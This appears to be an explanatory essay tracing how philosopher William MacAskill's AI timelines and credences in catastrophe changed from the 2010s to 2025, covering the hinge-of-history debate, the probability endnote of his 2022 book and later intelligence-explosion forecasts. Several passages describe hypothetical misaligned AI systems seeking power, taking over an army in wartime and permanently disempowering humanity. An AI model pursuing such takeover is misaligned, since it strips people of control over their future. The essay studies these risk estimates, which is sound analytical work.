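# How William MacAskill's views on AI timelines and the risk of catastrophe changed

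## What did MacAskill think about AI in the 2010s, and why did he doubt that this century was special?

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He co-founded Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, taught philosophy at Oxford, and now does research at Forethought. Much of his work is on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists have to ask which events could shape that future, and MacAskill has given quite different answers about artificial intelligence at different times.

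Those answers are of two kinds, AI timelines and credences in disaster. An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as human-level AI. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. A timeline does not determine a credence in disaster, since someone can expect human-level AI soon and still think it safe.

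A "probability of catastrophe" also means little without a stated event and period. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A permanent world tyranny could therefore qualify even if it killed no one. A plague that killed 95 percent of people might not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. Misaligned AI takeover is a narrower category, in which AI systems with goals nobody intended take control from humanity. The period matters as much as the event because a steady risk of 1 percent per decade adds up to nearly 10 percent over a century.

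### Seminars and a scare, 2012 to 2017

In 2012 and 2013 MacAskill attended the seminars for *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might soon surpass humanity, and that its goals would then determine the rest of history. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had found the seminars frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky", because he expected the work to have little impact. He added that he had been wrong, because the early work on misalignment became enormously influential. His complaint was about the usefulness of the research, so we can infer little from it about when he expected powerful AI or how dangerous he thought it would be. He was also recalling the seminars more than a decade later.

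MacAskill looked into AI timelines in 2017, during what he calls the "Great AI Timelines Scare". One participant in a later discussion recalled that a couple of leading safety researchers had begun to argue for five-year timelines, and that the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also unsettled people. MacAskill recalled the period on 21 December 2025, in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In that post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, charged that effective altruists, particularly those in Oxford, had held bad AI timelines. MacAskill offered the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord as a counterexample, since Ord's median in 2017 was about 15 years away. He wrote of himself, without giving a date, "I think I was wrong in my views on timelines then."

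Ord added in the same thread that in 2017 he had asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, to draw curves showing how likely they thought it was that AGI would have arrived by each year. Bostrom did not take part. The median of each curve is the year by which the person who drew it gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord's was 2034, which was also the middle of the group.

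Participants did not see one another's curves during the exercise, though colleagues may well have influenced each other beforehand. Ord put no other names to the dates, so the list does not show MacAskill's view. But six of the eight medians fell in 2035 or earlier, which makes it harder to explain his later scepticism as the common opinion at Oxford.

### The risk figures of 2019 and 2020

In *Ask Me Anything!*, a question-and-answer session that began on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 August 2019, MacAskill (2019) put total existential risk this century at less than 1 percent, down from an earlier estimate of about 20 percent. He also gave a less than 10 percent chance to a medium or fast "takeoff", such as AI progress doubling world output within six months at some point in the next hundred years. He asked readers to treat his answers as casual conversation and warned that he might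 well change his mind again.

One reader objected that a risk below 1 percent implies more than 99 percent confidence that AGI either will not arrive this century or will go well. Another pointed out that anyone who gives transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) a 10 percent chance this century must put the chance of extinction, if it comes, below 10 percent for the total risk to stay below 1 percent. MacAskill replied that he thought it very likely that transformative AI would not arrive this century, and also very likely that it would go well if it did, neither much more so than the other. He declined to give numbers for fear of anchoring himself. He counted a world with advanced AI but no jump to a faster rate of economic growth as one without transformative AI, and this was the outcome he mainly expected.

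He defended this with reference-class forecasting, or the outside view, which means predicting from base rates and long-run trends in similar cases, then adjusting only a little for the particulars. He argued that people have almost no record of successful long-range prediction, so a forecast for the next hundred years should start with the last hundred and give some thought to the last thousand and ten thousand. The relevant trend was two centuries of gradual automation. Machines often go from poor to superhuman at a single task in a few years, but moving from one task to the next, as from chess to Go, had been slow.

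He also expected AI systems to stay narrow, because general-purpose tools tend to be worse at each job than specialised ones. General-purpose language models have since proved this wrong, and he later concluded that forecasters who took the inside view, reasoning from a model of how AI itself develops, had done better.

His last premise was that new technology is safe by default. He imagined that the arms maker BAE Systems planned a new bomb, and that critics had publicly warned that a bad design would kill everyone in the company, including the board. He put the chance of the firm blowing itself up below 1 percent, and probably below 0.1 percent, even in a race with Lockheed Martin. The analogy is a good reply to the claim that developers simply don't care about safety. It is much weaker if a faulty design looks sound until it goes off, which is what many people who worry about misaligned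 AI fear. Another commenter pointed out that the incentive to avoid dying would not stop a slow drift towards bad values. MacAskill agreed that such drift was a worry and that work on AI might help with it.

MacAskill gave a fuller account in an interview published in January 2020, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). His 20 percent estimate had come from deferring to Ord. When he began a book on longtermism, he decided to work out his own opinion, so the fall from 20 to 1 percent came mostly from ending that deference, not from dramatic good news.

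MacAskill's own estimate of existential risk for the rest of the century was 0.1 to 1 percent, which he based on several considerations. He would put the existential risk of the past century no higher than 0.1 percent. He also reasoned that people rarely accept risks of death above 1 percent in ordinary life, and that even a United States that cared only about its own citizens should pay many trillions of dollars to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Finally, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 95 percent of humanity by 2100 at about 0.5 percent.

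These comparisons mostly concern mass death, but existential catastrophe also includes other outcomes. In the same conversation, MacAskill said that humanity would almost certainly fall far short of the best possible future, and he worried about a totalitarian state lasting until technology could make its values permanent. He did not think people would naturally call an AI-driven failure of that sort an existential risk. A reader who does count such outcomes would need a higher figure, perhaps much higher, even if they agreed with him about everything else.

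He attributed about 90 percent of the risk he counted to wartime, when states do things against their own interest. The AI takeover scenario he found most plausible was a war between the United States and China in which the losing side handed an automated army to an AI. Two years later he published an estimate of about 3 percent for the risk of misaligned AI takeover alone.

He was less exact about timing. He put the chance of a new, faster mode of economic growth in the next century, from AI or anything else, at roughly 10 percent. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, had just explained short AI timelines as pivotal events within about ten years. MacAskill called such timelines "quite unlikely" and thought it would be very bad for effective altruism to stake everything on them.

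He had also lost confidence in Bostrom's case. *Superintelligence* has four pages on deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, which trains large networks on examples or rewards. Bostrom's classic scenario begins with a very powerful agent that takes a command literally. Developers using deep learning start with a weak system and improve it gradually. They watch how it behaves and can switch it off. Their systems had also proved fairly good at learning fuzzy concepts. MacAskill knew that safety researchers had moved to other arguments. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described how humans could gradually lose influence to slightly misaligned systems. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute feared that training could produce a system with goals different from the ones it was rewarded for.

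MacAskill complained that so large a claim needed more than "a couple of blog posts". Wiblin answered that people could be right about a technology's importance before they understood exactly why it mattered, and put the chance of disastrously misaligned AI at more than 1 percent. MacAskill still considered work on AI extremely important. He had written in the forum session that society was far from worrying enough, whether the risk was 1 percent or 20 percent.

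### The hinge-of-history argument

MacAskill's low figures reflected a more general suspicion of anyone who claims to live at the decisive moment. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that "we live during the hinge of history", and many longtermists agreed. MacAskill challenged this view in a September 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and in a working paper a year later.

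He defined one time as more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living then, provided the recipient spends it on direct work instead of investing it. Influence therefore depends on how much is at stake and on whether people know enough to do anything about it. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all of history, but had no way of knowing it, had little influence in this sense.

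The definition is meant to help people choose between acting now and saving. MacAskill (2020) calculated in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that money earning a 5 percent real return grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Spending it today therefore makes sense for a longtermist only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

MacAskill knew of two views on which this century would be special. On the "time of perils" view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before the wisdom not to, and the danger will pass if we survive it. On the "value lock-in" view, some technology will soon let whoever controls it fix their values for the whole future. The best-known version of this view is Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. The argument is therefore relevant to AI, although it contains no forecast of when AI will arrive.

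MacAskill first asked how likely the claim was before looking at the evidence. In the post, he assumed civilisation could last at most a trillion years and gave it a 0.01 percent chance of lasting that long, which gives an expected lifespan of a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior probability that it is ours is one in a million. Counting only the first tenth of those centuries raises the probability to one in 100,000. The paper counts people instead of centuries. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion.

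A low prior alone is little reason to reject a claim, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, yet some order always comes up. MacAskill replied that the hinge claim, that we live at the most important moment of all time, is also "fishy", like a pack dealt in perfect sequence, which would make anyone suspect that it hadn't been shuffled. He thought people who reach that conclusion should likewise suspect their own reasoning, particularly because present events are more vivid than future ones and people who want more action against extinction have a motive to find the danger large.

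How much evidence would it take? Bayes' rule gives the answer in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

The last term is the Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the evidence is if we live in the most influential century than if we don't. If, for example, a million centuries are equally likely to be the most influential, the prior odds for our century are 1 to 999,999. A credence of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, so reaching it requires a Bayes factor of 999,999 ÷ 9, or about 111,000. MacAskill noted that a clinical trial with a p-value of 0.05 yields a factor of around 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive".

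He did not think the case for AI was nearly that strong. It consisted of informal arguments about the future that were not backed by data, an established trend or a well-understood mechanism, and few outside critics had tested it. People at the birth of Christianity, in the Reformation or during the world wars could also have thought their times decisive. If even one century in a hundred falsely seems decisive, then seeming decisive has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000.

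That estimate depends heavily on how one describes the evidence. Specific grounds for expecting machines to match human thought within decades are rarer than a general feeling of living in momentous times, and could have a far larger Bayes factor. MacAskill said in the paper that assessing Bostrom's arguments in depth would take him too far from his topic, so his conclusion about AI rests more on the type of evidence than on its content.

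He agreed that our time is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, its population is tiny compared with that of a possible interstellar civilisation, and its economy is growing too fast for the growth to last. At 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would reach 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. These considerations raised his credence to between 0.1 and 1 percent, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". When Wiblin pressed him in 2020, he said that the specific arguments about AI and other technologies raised it further, though still to less than 10 percent. He thought rapid growth might well distinguish the next few thousand years, but not the present generation in particular.

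Another of his arguments does not depend on the prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and knew nothing of the risks that longtermists now work on. We would surely prefer that such a person had passed their resources to us. MacAskill thought the same was true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970, because the idea of nuclear winter, population ethics as a serious field and the success of deep learning all came later. If influence has grown with knowledge, and knowledge keeps growing, our successors should have more influence than we do.

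### The critics

Ord replied in the comments that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that MacAskill had picked the wrong one. Extinction and lock-in can happen only once, and an early occurrence rules out a later one, so Ord argued that the probability should be concentrated in early centuries. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has not yet happened from the number of opportunities it has had. After about 2,000 human centuries without a decisive event, the rule gives roughly 1 in 2,000 for the next. But about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so measuring history in lives instead of centuries raises the figure to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent on the variant Ord preferred. Ordinary evidence could then raise it above 10 percent.

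MacAskill felt that "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat" when Ord used Laplace's rule to set the prior. Under that rule, the first human being would have had a 50 percent credence in being the strongest person ever, even while expecting billions of successors. In a world of only three people, their probabilities of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that pre-empt later ones, not for superlatives like strength. He also argued that MacAskill's prior proved too much, because it made extinction or lock-in next century almost impossible before anyone had examined a single risk. But he conceded that the simplest version of his own prior implies that the decisive event should already have happened. Neither prior looks secure, and MacAskill's argument needs his to be close to right.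 Even a modest chance that Ord's is better would raise the starting probability to about 1 percent.

Christiano argued that the world economy has sped up sharply before, and that an outside view that accounts for those accelerations should give a probability of well over 10 percent to another acceleration within a century. MacAskill settled on about 10 percent, so they disagreed less about the number than about its implications. He pointed out that fast change also ruins long-term plans, and that people living through earlier accelerations would not have known how to steer them.

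Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credited as a major influence on the post, disputed the inductive argument. He noted that Alan Turing and other pioneers had discussed the dangers of thinking machines decades earlier, and argued that the first people to enter a neglected field usually achieve more per person than those who join much later. MacAskill told Wiblin that he had been mistaken about what a longtermist could have known in the 1950s, but he still believed that such a person would have done better to pass resources on.

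MacAskill's colleague Andreas Mogensen replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will have an astronomically long future, whereas Parfit thought our time critical precisely because we might not have one. If we instead treat the number of people to come, N million, as uncertain, the prior that we are among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over the possible futures. This can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, some thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

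One in 77,000 is still small, and MacAskill had an answer. In a March 2020 correction to the forum post, he explained that he meant the probability conditional on a long future. He reasoned that anyone who thinks we are in a time of perils, and will probably survive it if we act wisely, must also think it fairly likely that we are the few pivotal people in a vast history. That seems right, and it means his opponents must defend a surprising claim. But it does not show that the danger is small, because whether there will be a vast history is the question in dispute.

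Mogensen's criticism of the inductive argument is harder to answer. MacAskill counted recruiting new altruists as investment but changing a society's values as direct work, and he gave no principle for the distinction. If investment means giving something up now for a benefit in the distant future, then nearly everything a longtermist does is investment. Comparing centuries is also not enough, because someone deciding whether to spend or save needs to know which does more good today. Direct work may well achieve more now than it could have in 1600, but if the returns to saving have risen by the same amount, the trend gives no reason to wait.

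## What odds did he give in What We Owe the Future in 2022?

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism for general readers. He still doubted that we live at the most influential time ever, but in the book's *End Notes* he called the case for living at an "enormously influential time" very strong. Apart from the unsustainable pace of economic growth, that case rests largely on technologies, including AI, that could determine how the future goes.

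### Lock-in, takeover and stagnation

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson identified the book's main concern as value lock-in, the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. Some values have already lasted a long time. Confucianism, for example, was a fairly obscure school until the Han dynasty's officials adopted it, and it stayed influential for more than a thousand years. But every ruler so far has died, and successors can change course.

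MacAskill thought human-level AI could remove that limit. Software can be moved from one machine to the next indefinitely, so an AI system need never die, a point he credited to the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a government staffed its army and civil service with AI systems that pursued exactly the goals it gave them, no death, coup or election would force those goals to change. The systems would work as intended, and the danger is that the government's goals would be bad and become permanent. MacAskill allowed that many separate systems might together have the same effect as a single all-powerful one.

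He discussed misaligned AI only after this, and he objected to classifying AI takeover as human extinction. Some takeovers would leave people alive, and even if one killed everyone, AI agents would carry on a civilisation of their own. He wrote that what is at stake is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues". He left open how good or bad an AI civilisation would be.

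MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in August 2022 that AI systems might care about alien things with "no moral value at all" and leave humanity "entirely disempowered". The writer Erik Hoel therefore caricatured him in *Book Review* by accusing the leaders of effective altruism of flirting with the idea that a genocide of humanity by AI would be bad only if the wrong values got locked in. MacAskill did think that how bad a takeover would be depends heavily on what the AI systems value, and many of his critics consider that question nearly settled.

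MacAskill also feared that technological progress might stall. Research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen slightly, which suggests that new ideas are getting much harder to find. Falling birth rates make a stall more likely. A stalled world would still have nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, so it would be stuck in the time of perils. *Short summary of What We Owe The Future* compares this to a climber stranded on a cliff face in worsening weather, for whom staying put is the dangerous choice.

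He thought stagnation could last a long time. If it has a 90 percent chance of lasting two centuries and a 10 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length is 1,180 years (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000). He also wrote that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, because faster AI might prevent stagnation.

### The numbers in endnote 2.22

MacAskill put most of his own probabilities in a single endnote, number 2.22. He warned that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out. For the period to 2100 he described four possible trajectories:

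| Trajectory | Credence |
|---|---|
| Growth slows, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Growth becomes faster than exponential, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth continues at about 2–4% a year | 25% |
| A global catastrophe kills billions of people | 10% |

He put the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3 percent, though he found the phrase "misaligned with human preferences" vague. He separately put the chance of civilisation ending by other means at 0.1 to 1 percent, chiefly through engineered pathogens, automated weapons and technologies nobody has thought of yet. In 2020 he had given the same range for all existential risk, including AI. Adding the risk of takeover brings the 2022 total to between 3.1 and 4 percent, still far below Ord's one in six.

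MacAskill gave much higher odds of value lock-in, at more than 10 percent this century and more than 80 percent at some point if civilisation lasts that long. The locked-in values could be good, so these are not odds of disaster. But he said he was much more concerned about the lock-in of bad human values than about misaligned takeover. He expected that a civilisation that survived would still fall far short of the best possible future, so he saw more to gain from improving civilisation than from prolonging it.

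In the book, MacAskill reported other people's AI timelines but never directly stated his own, and the endnote gives no date for human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model by comparing AI with biological systems, such as the human brain or the whole of evolution. Her best guess was a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Her colleague Tom Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at around 8 percent.

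The usual figure for MacAskill's own view comes from Eli Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a critique posted on 1 September. Lifland, who belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, assumed that nearly all of the 30 percent for faster growth came from transformative AI, then added the 3 percent for takeover to get about 33 percent for transformative AI by 2100. The inference is reasonable, but the estimate could be too high if something other than AI drives the growth or if the 30 percent already includes takeover, and too low if transformative AI arrives without the growth.

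Even so, 33 percent is low compared with the forecasts MacAskill cited. Cotra's most conservative assumptions still gave a 50 percent chance by 2090. But 33 percent is much higher than the roughly 10 percent MacAskill gave in 2020 to any new, faster mode of growth within a century. He remained unimpressed by very short timelines. In the August interview he pointed out that exactly five years had passed since the five-year forecasts of 2017. In the endnote he said that so much uncertainty made him keener on building up a careful, altruistic movement for later decades than on, say, AI policy work that matters only if AGI comes soon.

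### Lifland's critique

Lifland estimated a 35 percent chance of misaligned AI takeover this century, about an 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100, and a 5 percent chance of stagnation. He based the takeover figure on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which split the argument for AI catastrophe into six steps. Each probability below assumes the earlier steps have happened. The AI systems in these steps can plan, understand the world well enough to overpower people, and outperform humans at tasks that bring power.

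| Step | Lifland's probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2100 | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that seek power but look attractive to deploy | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

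Multiplying the six gives 35 percent. Lifland first published 40 percent, then corrected it after a reader noticed a multiplication error. He expected alignment to be hard mainly because it is difficult to control an agent far more capable than oneself. He liked the analogy of a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. He saw little hope in existing alignment techniques, and more in using weaker AI systems to help with the research.

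One commenter found it suspicious that six very different questions all got answers between 75 and 95 percent. Lifland agreed that it was a little suspicious, but replied that Carlsmith had broken a claim he already took seriously into steps, so there was no reason to expect the answers to spread evenly between 0 and 100. That is fair, but it also means that multiplying the answers adds less independent support than it seems to. Carlsmith's own estimate was initially 5 percent by 2070, and he later raised it above 10 percent. Two reviewers of his report, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, gave more than 77 and 65 percent. Lifland said that on further reflection he could end up anywhere from 10 to 90 percent.

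On timelines, he noted that one of Cotra's estimates assumes that training would take as much computation as all animals in history have performed, and still gives a 50 percent chance by 2100. He treated this as a soft lower bound. He also thought eighty years was a very long time to refine methods that already looked somewhat promising, especially since AI had begun to speed up AI research.

Lifland's timeline explains much of the difference between his estimate of stagnation and MacAskill's. He gave transformative AI an 80 percent chance of arriving, which left at most 20 percent for stagnation, and he gave stagnation a quarter of that. MacAskill's figures left 67 percent for worlds without transformative AI, and he gave stagnation about half of that. Lifland also thought that if progress stalled, some country would probably try human cloning or genetic enhancement. He suspected that economic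 statistics miss much of what the internet has done for research.

The takeover estimates differ by a factor of almost 12, and we can split that factor in the same way:

risk of takeover = chance of transformative AI × risk of takeover if it arrives

MacAskill's figures imply a risk of about 9 percent if transformative AI arrives (3 ÷ 33), and Lifland's imply about 44 percent (35 ÷ 80). Their overall estimates differ partly because Lifland thought transformative AI was about 2.4 times as likely to arrive (80 ÷ 33), but more because he thought it would be about 4.8 times as dangerous if it did (44 ÷ 9). MacAskill's 3 percent would have risen to about 7 percent if he had accepted only Lifland's timeline, and to about 14 percent if he had accepted only Lifland's view of the danger.

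The larger factor is mostly about how hard alignment is, but it also covers whether people would deploy dangerous systems and whether they could recover from early failures. Another reason the split is approximate is that Lifland counted only takeovers that amount to an existential catastrophe and assumed that no other catastrophe came first, while MacAskill counted any misaligned takeover.

MacAskill did not explain in the endnote why he thought the danger so much smaller. Lifland mentions that MacAskill had praised researcher Ben Garfinkel's sceptical review of Carlsmith's report. People who read Lifland's draft also told him that MacAskill's numbers were closer to his own impression of the arguments than to a view adjusted for his peers' beliefs. MacAskill had stopped deferring to Ord when he began the book, so some of the gap may reflect how much each man deferred to others.

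### War, AI and the book's readers

MacAskill added in the endnote that most of the risk we face comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Lifland thought this might be technically true if "cold war" is defined loosely, but that it was misleading about how an AI takeover would probably happen. The claim also seems to conflict with a 2022 forum comment in which MacAskill, replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, counted himself among those who think that "the large majority of the risk comes from AI".

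The two statements are compatible, because a catastrophe caused by AI could happen during a war. A war could lead a government to hand its weapons to an AI that then takes over, which was the takeover scenario MacAskill had found most plausible in 2020. The endnote's numbers also support the forum comment, since takeover makes up 3 of the 3.1 to 4 percentage points. But if the remark about war also covers takeover, at least a third of the takeover risk must arise during great-power conflict, and nearly half if the other risks are at the bottom of his range. He gave no argument for that in the endnote.

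Little in the book's main text suggests that MacAskill thought most existential risk came from AI. In a November 2022 review, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, the journalist Kelsey Piper noted that most longtermists put the risk of losing control to AI well above 3 percent. Her central objection was that the book had not convinced her that any of its proposals would matter on the vast time scales it discusses. She also disagreed with MacAskill about how AI was most likely to go wrong. He worried that people would know how to give AI systems goals but would choose parochial ones. Piper thought it more likely that people would not know how to set the goals at all, because current training methods produce goals that nobody programmed in or understands.

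Improving this century's values is urgent if AI will faithfully carry them out. If AI will ignore them, moral progress does little to help, and the priority is to make sure that humanity has a future. Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, who write the newsletter Future Matters, thought Piper had found the main disagreement between longtermists who liked the book and those who had major reservations.

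MacAskill had already explained some of his choices in forum comments. He was writing for people who found the idea of improving the long-term future crazy, and he wanted to show them that there were many ways to do it. Ranking those ways would have taken "another few books", and the ranking might soon have been out of date. For an audience of effective altruists, he would have included far more numbers and far more on AI. He also mentioned tests of public reactions, in which AI risk had done worse than longtermism or existential risk in general. Many people, he said, associated AI risk with tech bros or doomsday cults.

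So the amount of space he gave AI in the book is poor evidence of how much he worried about it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 3 percent, which he published in an endnote for engaged readers. Lifland accepted that MacAskill was being honest but disliked the approach, because newcomers might feel misled when they joined the movement and found that most people there put AI first. Other commenters thought making longtermism respectable was very valuable. One reader shared Lifland's worry about misleading newcomers but was warier of publishing numbers, because people tend to anchor on guesses such as Ord's one in six.

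MacAskill replied to Lifland on 6 September but did not defend his own numbers. He said he was too overloaded to engage fully, praised the post as "an excellent example of constructive critical engagement" and thanked Lifland for sending him a draft.

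## Why did he come to expect human-level AI within years?

In March 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines. He now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards even more seriously, meaning a very rapid rise in AI ability once AI does much of the work of improving AI. He didn't say when he had changed his mind, but in August 2022 he was still citing five-year forecasts from 2017 as a reason for caution, so the change came in the two and a half years between.

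He took the date seriously but gave no probability, so he may not have thought it likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought and published the same month, comes closer to a forecast. They saw a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. They thought AI would probably match the research effort of all human scientists within two decades, and that an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century. They were less settled about when AI would equal the best human researchers. In one version of the paper they thought this "fairly likely" to happen "within the coming years", but in the web edition they wrote "within the coming decade or two".

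So he probably saw three to five years as the early part of a wide range. Even so, his view had changed a lot since 2022, when his figures implied only about a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100.

### The reasons he gave

MacAskill's earlier scepticism had rested on the outside view. In the interview he said that he had been informally comparing it with the inside view since 2017, and that the inside view had proved more accurate. People who reasoned from how things work had made better predictions about the spread of COVID, the arrival of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some of them had bet on their beliefs and earned far more than the market.

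MacAskill compared the growth of AI to the spread of COVID. Anyone who took the virus's exponential growth seriously in early 2020 could see that it would soon disrupt much steadier trends in ordinary life. He thought AI could similarly disrupt a century-long trend of stable technological progress.

He wished he had tracked the forecasts more formally, and the lack of a formal record weakens his argument. He chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out, and he left out the failed five-year forecasts of 2017. Even a perfect record would only be a reason to listen to inside-view arguments about when human-level AI will arrive or what will happen next, and would not supply a date for its arrival.

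His second reason was better evidence about AI itself. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, an ability he called crucial. On one, RE-Bench, they matched experts at improving machine-learning systems when both had up to about four hours. The length of the tasks that models could generally complete was doubling roughly every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated this trend "naively" and concluded that AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years.

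This is his most direct evidence that human-level AI will arrive soon. It also suggests that change will be fast afterwards, because AI that can do machine-learning research can help build its successors. But the tests consist of well-defined problems with quick feedback. As the paper acknowledges, real researchers have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

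He also pointed to the growth of the inputs to AI. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, added roughly another factor of three. Together, these were equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year. From GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4, a useful assistant, the equivalent increase was at most a millionfold, not counting improvements made after training. At 30-fold a year, another millionfold increase would take just over four years.

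The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was large, but nobody knows whether another leap of that size would be enough to reach human-level AI. The growth rates are stronger evidence about what would happen afterwards, because they indicate how fast the supply of AI labour could grow once that labour is useful.

MacAskill's last reason was that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. The next five to ten years should therefore bring unusually fast progress. This gave him a reason to single out the present decade, which he had lacked when he wrote about the hinge of history.

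He and Moorhouse estimated that training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before they met limits on electricity and other inputs, which would take about six years at 4.5-fold a year. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given later year should fall, unless better algorithms make up the difference. The one-off surge in investment is therefore a reason to expect human-level AI early, but not to expect fast change afterwards, because the surge may be over by then.

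### A century of progress in a decade

The paper's main claim is that the technology we would have by 2125 at the past century's rate of progress could all arrive within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think at their normal speed, so they have a tenth of the time for each decision.

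Human research effort grows by 4 or 5 percent a year. In the interview, MacAskill compared this with algorithmic efficiency alone, which was improving about tenfold a year (roughly 3 × 3). The paper's slightly different calculation combines two trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers that companies could run would therefore grow 25-fold a year. This is an increase of 2,400 percent, 600 times the human rate of 4 percent.

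While AI contributes little to research, this growth hardly affects total research effort. But once AI and humans contribute equally, the total grows 13-fold in a year. If each supplies one unit of effort at first, a year later humans supply 1.04 and AI supplies 25, which raises the total from 2 to about 26.

More effort does not produce proportionally more progress, however. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from growth economics:

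growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so 100 times the effort gives only about 30 times the progress. Dividing by A^2.4 makes each further advance harder than the last.

To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40 percent a year to offset the increasing difficulty of research. Over ten years, research effort must therefore increase by a factor of 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620. The table compares this requirement with their scenarios for the decade after AI matches human research effort.

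| Research effort | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4% | 1.5-fold |
| Total needed for a century of progress | about 100% | about 600-fold |
| AI, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| AI, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement. It still yields more than 300 years of progress in a decade. MacAskill therefore says the conclusion does not depend on AI that improves itself, or even on AI that surpasses human intelligence. A large and fast-growing supply of human-level researchers would be enough.

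According to the paper, even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, research effort would still grow by 24 percent a year, six times the human rate. But at that pace it would grow less than ninefold in a decade, far short of the 600-fold increase that a century of progress requires.

### The three feedback loops

MacAskill expects AI to improve itself. He worked with Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, by then a co-founder of Forethought, to distinguish three ways this could happen.

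In the software loop, AI designs better algorithms, which produce better AI, which designs still better algorithms. This loop would probably come first, because companies can install new software immediately. But it keeps going only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If performance rises only 1.5-fold, the burst of progress soon fades. The paper's example of a loop that faded is the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which presumably helped Xerox's engineers work faster but did not lead to explosive progress in photocopier technology.

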